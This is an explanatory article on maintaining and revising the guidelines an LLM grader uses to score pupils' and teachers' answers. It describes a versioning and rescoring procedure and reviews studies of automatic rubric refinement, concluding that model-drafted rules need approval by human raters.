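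A scoring decision probably carries over to a new model better than a correction for the old model's mistakes. The decision that pupils need not name a constraint doesn't depend on which model does the grading. The extra example connecting "accessible squares" with the rubric was added because GPT-4 had missed the connection, and a newer model may not need it. At another school, the model may make the same mistakes, but the teachers may want pupils to name a constraint. Even within one school, the Vanderbilt researchers needed a different prompt for each task, although they could write all of them by the same procedure.

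### A procedure for revising guidelines

A team can handle all this with a numbered document, a log and a small set of test answers. This log is invented, apart from the ruling and the example it mentions:

| Version | Change | Reason | What to rescore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Rubric and first guidelines | Calibration round | Nothing yet |
| 1.1 | Ruling: pupils need not name a constraint | Raters gave 1 and 2 | "No" answers that miss the difference in rainfall |
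| 1.2 | Model correction: example with "accessible squares" | GPT-4 missed the connection | Model's scores only |
| 2.0 | New model, tested with and without the 1.2 example | Old model withdrawn | Fixed test, then the model's scores |

For each revision, the team would:

1. **Save the old version.** Record the date, the exact model and the reason for the change, and store every score with the version that produced it. If a pupil appeals, the teacher can then find the rule that applied.
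2. **Decide who has to approve it.** A new ruling needs both raters. One person can add a correction for the model, as long as it doesn't change what earns a point.
3. **Rescore the affected answers.** After a new ruling, the raters rescore the answers within its scope, preferably without seeing the old scores. The LLM grader can rescore everything, because that costs little. Any score that changes outside the ruling's scope needs a person to look at it.
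4. **Run the fixed test.** This should contain a few answers for each ruling, some undisputed answers at each score, and any answers that an earlier edit broke. It is there to catch damage, so the team shouldn't report its results as the grader's accuracy.
5. **Keep the change or withdraw it.** Compare the errors it corrects with the errors it introduces, and count a 4 that becomes a 0 as worse than a 2 that becomes a 1.

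The team should also run the fixed test whenever it changes the model, and every few weeks even if nothing seems to have changed, because providers can update a model without announcing it. Some scores will differ by chance. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark the same assignments five times, between 87% and 99% of the assignments got the same degree class every time, depending on the model. Running the old version twice shows how much variation to expect by chance, which the team can then compare with the difference between the old and new versions.

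Deciding when to stop revising is harder. Suppose six pupils in a year group praise the faulty arrow. The first correction fixes four of their scores but makes two other scores wrong. A more detailed correction fixes all six but makes five others wrong, a net gain of one, and somebody has to reread the whole year group's scores to find the new errors. A teacher could score those six answers by hand in a few minutes. After two failed attempts, it is usually sensible to withdraw the correction and have the grader refer such answers to a person.

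If the same kind of answer appears every year, the team should rewrite the question. The old scored examples and test answers may then no longer fit, and the raters will need a new calibration round.

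## Can a language model write or repair the guidelines itself?

A language model can write guidelines that bring an LLM grader's scores closer to human scores, sometimes by a wide margin, but these may not be the rules the raters used. Two raters who have argued about an answer know why they gave it 2 points, while a model given only the answer and the score has to infer the reason.

### Learning from scores

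*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method called AutoCalibrate. It needs texts, such as news summaries, that experts have already scored. GPT-4 reads several small samples of these texts and, for each sample, drafts criteria that might explain the scores. A program keeps the drafts that bring GPT-4's own scores closest to the experts', as measured by correlation. GPT-4 then revises each of these drafts after seeing texts on which it and the experts strongly disagreed, and the program returns the best version.

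On two collections of news summaries, the average rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.58 to 0.64 and from 0.49 to 0.53. The comparison prompt had no criteria, so these results show only that inferred criteria are better than none.

*A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to short answers. Its system, GradeOpt, edits only a separate list of "adaptation rules", which serve as guidelines. It can't change the question, key concept or rubric, which experts wrote. GPT-4o acts as a grader, a reflector that explains errors, and a refiner that rewrites the rules.

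1. The grader scores a batch of 64 answers that people have already scored, and explains each score.
2. A program collects the wrong scores and draws small groups of up to eight.
3. For each group, the reflector explains the mistakes and suggests rules that would have prevented them.
4. The refiner adds, edits or removes rules accordingly.
5. The program tests the new lists on a validation set and keeps the four with the highest kappa.
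6. The cycle runs up to three times on each batch, for up to five batches. It ends early if kappa stops improving.

After the first batch, half of each new batch resembles the answers that the grader found hardest, and the rest is random.

The researchers tested GradeOpt on eight questions for mathematics teachers, many of them about what a student's work shows. Average kappa rose from 0.43 with the experts' rubric alone to 0.68. On 11 criteria for high-school physics answers, it rose from 0.52 to 0.66. These are big gains, but each teacher question had only about 25 validation answers and 50 test answers. Larger sets of answers from new teachers, collected for two of the questions, gave a better test:

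| Kappa, experts' rubric → with GradeOpt's rules | Original test answers | New teachers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.76 → 0.88 | 0.49 → 0.52 |
| Question 2 | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.70 |

The rules still helped, but much less. When GradeOpt revised the rules for question 1 using 100 of the new answers, kappa rose to 0.64. Some of the original rules had probably fitted the first group of teachers too closely.

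CARO, a later system from some of the same researchers, corrects one kind of error at a time, such as giving 1 point to answers that deserve 0. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, argue that a model asked to fix several kinds of error at once writes vague rules that fix none of them well. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, average kappa across three collections was 0.22 with the rubric alone, 0.47 with GradeOpt and 0.56 with CARO. CARO also tries rules that combine several corrections, but in 93% of cases the best prompt came from a correction aimed at one kind of error. The Vanderbilt researchers made a similar choice by hand when they picked out GPT-4's most common fault.

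### Starting from one line

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, let the model rewrite the whole rubric. Their method uses 200 human-scored essays, 100 for finding errors and 100 for validation. In each round, the model scores ten essays from the first group and explains its scores. It then reads its explanations alongside the human scores and writes a new rubric. The method tests this rubric on the validation essays and keeps it only if QWK rises. After ten rounds, it returns the best rubric.

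The researchers tried three starting points: the official rubric for human raters, a simplified version of it, and an instruction that only told the model to "rate the response on a scale of 1 to 6" (or 1 to 5) based on its content. The ASAP essays come from a public collection of school writing, and the TOEFL essays come from a test for English learners.

| QWK, before → after revision | ASAP essays | TOEFL essays |
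|---|---|---|
| Official rubric | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Simplified rubric | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| One line | 0.17 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

After revision using 200 human scores, the one-line rubric did better than the unrevised official rubric on both sets of essays. The revision had also made it longer than one line. When the official rubric was revised in the same way, it reached 0.46 on the ASAP essays, almost the same as the one-line rubric's 0.48. On these essays, the human scores seem to have mattered more than the starting text.

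Some of the gain may also have come from learning how generous the raters were. Rao and Callison-Burch brought models much closer to human scores just by raising every essay score by one level. Harada and colleagues didn't test whether a similar adjustment would have done as well as a new rubric.

Revision helped four of the five models on the ASAP essays, by up to 0.47, and only two on the TOEFL essays, by up to 0.19.

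Harada and colleagues compare their method to human calibration, in which either rater may change their mind when two disagree. But the method always treats the human score as correct, so if a tired rater gave an essay the wrong score, the model may write a rule to justify it.

### Adding the raters' reasons

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, tested whether raters' written reasons help. Netflix uses LLM judges to check short messages that tell viewers why it recommends a title. Human raters pass or fail sample messages on each criterion and write a reason for every failure.

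A model revises the judge's rubric after reading the judge's errors, which include messages that the judge and the rater both failed, but for different reasons. For example, if the rater failed a message for misdescribing a film and the judge failed it for being too long, their verdicts match, but the judge may well pass a short message that misdescribes a film.

The researchers compared this method with one that corrected only wrong verdicts, using three criteria and eight runs for each:

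- On one criterion, every revision based on verdicts alone made the judge worse, so the program kept the original rubric. With reasons, the judge caught more bad messages and passed slightly more good ones.
- On another, the judge caught more bad messages with reasons than without, but wrongly rejected more good ones.
- On the last, the original rubric already worked so well that neither method made much difference.

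This is good evidence that reasons help when a rubric has room to improve, though the method with reasons also gave the model more cases to learn from. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential, so outsiders can't tell what kind of rule the model had been unable to infer from the scores.

A model can also get the reasons it lacks from a human expert. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, an extension of GradeOpt. The model reads the rubric and some scored answers, then writes questions for a grading expert about anything unclear. The researchers point out that rubrics often contain specialist terms that scored answers can't explain. The system tests each reply on validation answers and discards those that lead to wrong scores. The reflector uses the rest to suggest new rules.

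On six of the teacher questions, average kappa was 0.67, against 0.60 for GradeOpt. The expert had too many questions to answer, so another LLM answered the rest, and the study doesn't separate the expert's contribution from the LLM's. Still, asking a rater one question, such as "Does a pupil have to name a constraint?", could replace a lot of guessing from scores.

### When models agree with each other but not with people

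Collecting human scores and reasons takes time, so it would be convenient if models could repair a rubric without them. Several LLM judges could score the same texts, and an editor could clarify the rubric's wording wherever they disagreed. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the editor.

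They used three public collections with human ratings:

| Collection | Material | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 400 news summaries | Three experts score four qualities from 1 to 5 |
| HealthBench | 1,000 items from medical conversations | Physicians decide whether a response meets a criterion |
| USR Topical-Chat | 360 chat responses | Three people rate six qualities |

The procedure made one pass through each rubric:

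1. The editor split the rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria.
2. The judges marked each clause as pass, fail or not applicable on a fifth of the material, with a short reason.
3. A program calculated how often each pair of judges disagreed on each clause. It picked the most disputed ones, up to five for each quality and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrote each chosen clause once, after reading the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the new clause came with examples on which all five had agreed.
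5. The judges scored the remaining four-fifths with the new rubric.

The editor never saw a human rating. Another step would have handed simple checks to a computer program, but the editor found no clause that suited the available checks.

Almost any rewriting might make judges agree more, particularly if it adds examples, so Han and Kim made a control version of each rubric. The same editor rewrote the same number of clauses, 23 in all, but a program picked them at random from those not chosen for disagreement. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main scoring began. They recorded this plan in their own version-controlled files, not in an outside registry.

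Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for the summaries, F1 for the medical items and a rank correlation for the chat responses, so these figures are comparable only within a row.

| | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Random other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
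| Summaries: with people | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical items: among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Medical items: with people | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chat responses: among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Chat responses: with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). This was 0.074 more than the change in the control, so it mattered which clauses the editor rewrote. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain in expert agreement is possible but a large one is unlikely.

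The other two collections showed no clear effect. On chat responses, the gain among the judges was 0.027, below the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. On the medical items, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which wasn't significant after correction for the nine planned tests. The editor had changed only five of the 34 medical criteria, affecting 15% of the items, so an overall effect would have been hard to detect.

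Rewriting the disputed clauses also led to slightly lower agreement with people than the control did on all three collections. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that agreement among models will bring the models closer to people.

The likely explanation is that a guideline can make judges agree on the wrong score. Suppose five judges disagree about whether "No, because neither design follows the rules for the schoolyard" earns 1 point or 2. An editor who doesn't know the Vanderbilt raters' ruling could reasonably write that pupils must name a constraint to earn 2 points. All five judges would then give the answer 1 point, though the raters ruled that it earns 2.

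The result calls for caution because the editor and three of the judges are Claude models, which may read new wording in the same way, and because the gain among judges appeared in only one collection. But whatever the size of that gain, an editor without human information can't know which reading the raters intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among models to find unclear clauses, and human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

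Agreement among models is also a poor test of a newly written criterion. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, chose criteria that separated responses well and got consistent scores from different judges. About 18% of these criteria didn't fit the task. Checking what the criteria meant before choosing them removed the problem.

Applied to the dispute over unnamed constraints, the three kinds of information give a model very different amounts to work with:

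| What the model sees | What it can learn | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | The raters gave this answer 2 points and the grader gave it 1 | Which feature earned the extra point |
| Raters' recorded reasons | The rubric asks for an understanding of constraints, not for their names | How to score vague answers the raters never discussed |
| Disagreement among models | The wording allows both 1 and 2 | Which score the raters want |

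### Is the inferred rule the one the raters meant?

A whole set of scores, like a single scored example, can fit several different rules. On the Engineering Task, only about 15 of the 161 pupils earned 2 points. Suppose a model reads some of their answers and infers that a "no" earns 2 points if it mentions cost, accessibility or "the rules". The raters' actual ruling is that a general understanding of the design constraints is enough. These invented answers show where the two rules differ:

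| Answer | Raters' ruling | Inferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| "No, because both designs cost too much." | 2 | 2 |
| "No, because neither design follows the rules." | 2 | 2 |
| "No, because a wheelchair couldn't get across either one." | 2 | 1 |
| "No, because another test would cost too much." | 1 | 2 |

If the validation set contains only answers like the first two, both rules get perfect scores. A validation set made from a tenth of the class would probably contain just one or two answers worth 2 points, so this could easily happen.

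An example from GradeOpt shows how much a model can infer from one score. The question asked teachers what a student understood about the heights of objects and the lengths of their shadows. One teacher wrote that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. The experts gave this answer 2 points and GPT-4o gave it 1. The reflector proposed that such an answer should score 2 "even if it lacks specific evidence from the student's work", and the refiner added the rule.

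That may be what the experts meant. But they might also have thought the answer contained enough evidence, or they might have been lenient. With this rule, the grader could give full marks to teachers who explain proportions correctly, even if they never look at the student's work. GradeOpt can't edit the experts' rubric, but an added rule like this can still change how the grader applies it.

Research on people's preferences shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for inferring a short list of principles, called a constitution, from people's choices between pairs of texts. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that lists with quite different contents could predict such choices about equally well. Even with a fixed list, an LLM that read the principles picked the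 same response as a simple majority vote among them only 73% of the time.

The difference matters when next year's pupils write different answers. It also matters when a pupil asks why an answer lost a point, because a rule about certain words is hard to defend if nobody on the staff chose it.

Inferred rules can still reveal an unstated convention, such as giving 2 points for a trade-off between cost and absorption. The raters can then decide whether to keep it.

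### Letting a model draft and raters approve

The safest use of these methods is probably to have a model draft guidelines and ask the raters to approve them. Netflix does part of this by requiring a person to review any automatically revised rubric before it goes live and keeping the old version available. Its experts also rewrite the guidelines when the weekly checks keep revealing the same problem. However, the judges never drifted far enough from the raters during the five-week live test to trigger an automatic revision, so the review step hasn't been tested in the live service.

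Approval can easily become a formality, because a well-written rule sounds sensible even when it is wrong. The raters should therefore score some test answers before they read the draft. A team could combine the methods like this, although no published study has tested the whole procedure:

1. **Give the model the evidence.** This includes the rubric, the raters' log of reasons, and the answers affected by one kind of error, such as 2s that the grader scored as 1s.
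2. **Ask for two different rules.** Both should fit the scores. The model also writes a few short answers on which the rules would give different results.
3. **Have the raters score those answers.** They work separately, without seeing either rule, and discuss any differences.
4. **Choose or rewrite a rule.** Both raters approve the final wording and record their reason.
5. **Test it.** The team runs the grader on the validation set, then on the test set.

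The answers about the wheelchair and the cost of another test would work well in the third step. A rater can score both in under a minute, and together they distinguish the two rules better than 20 more answers about the designs' cost would.

Repairing guidelines needn't take many rounds. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), staff on a bioinformatics course compared their scores with GPT-4o's and revised the rubric by hand. One round was often enough to fix most systematic errors, and they expected further rounds to overfit. Computing costs are also unlikely to be the obstacle, since CARO's researchers estimate them at about $2 per grading task. The raters' time is scarcer, and a model saves most of it by sorting errors and drafting text.

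Sometimes the raters will reject a rule that predicts their scores well. They may have been rewarding something, such as longer answers, that they don't want to reward. In that case they should correct their scores before changing the prompt, or the next automatic revision will probably produce the same rule again.
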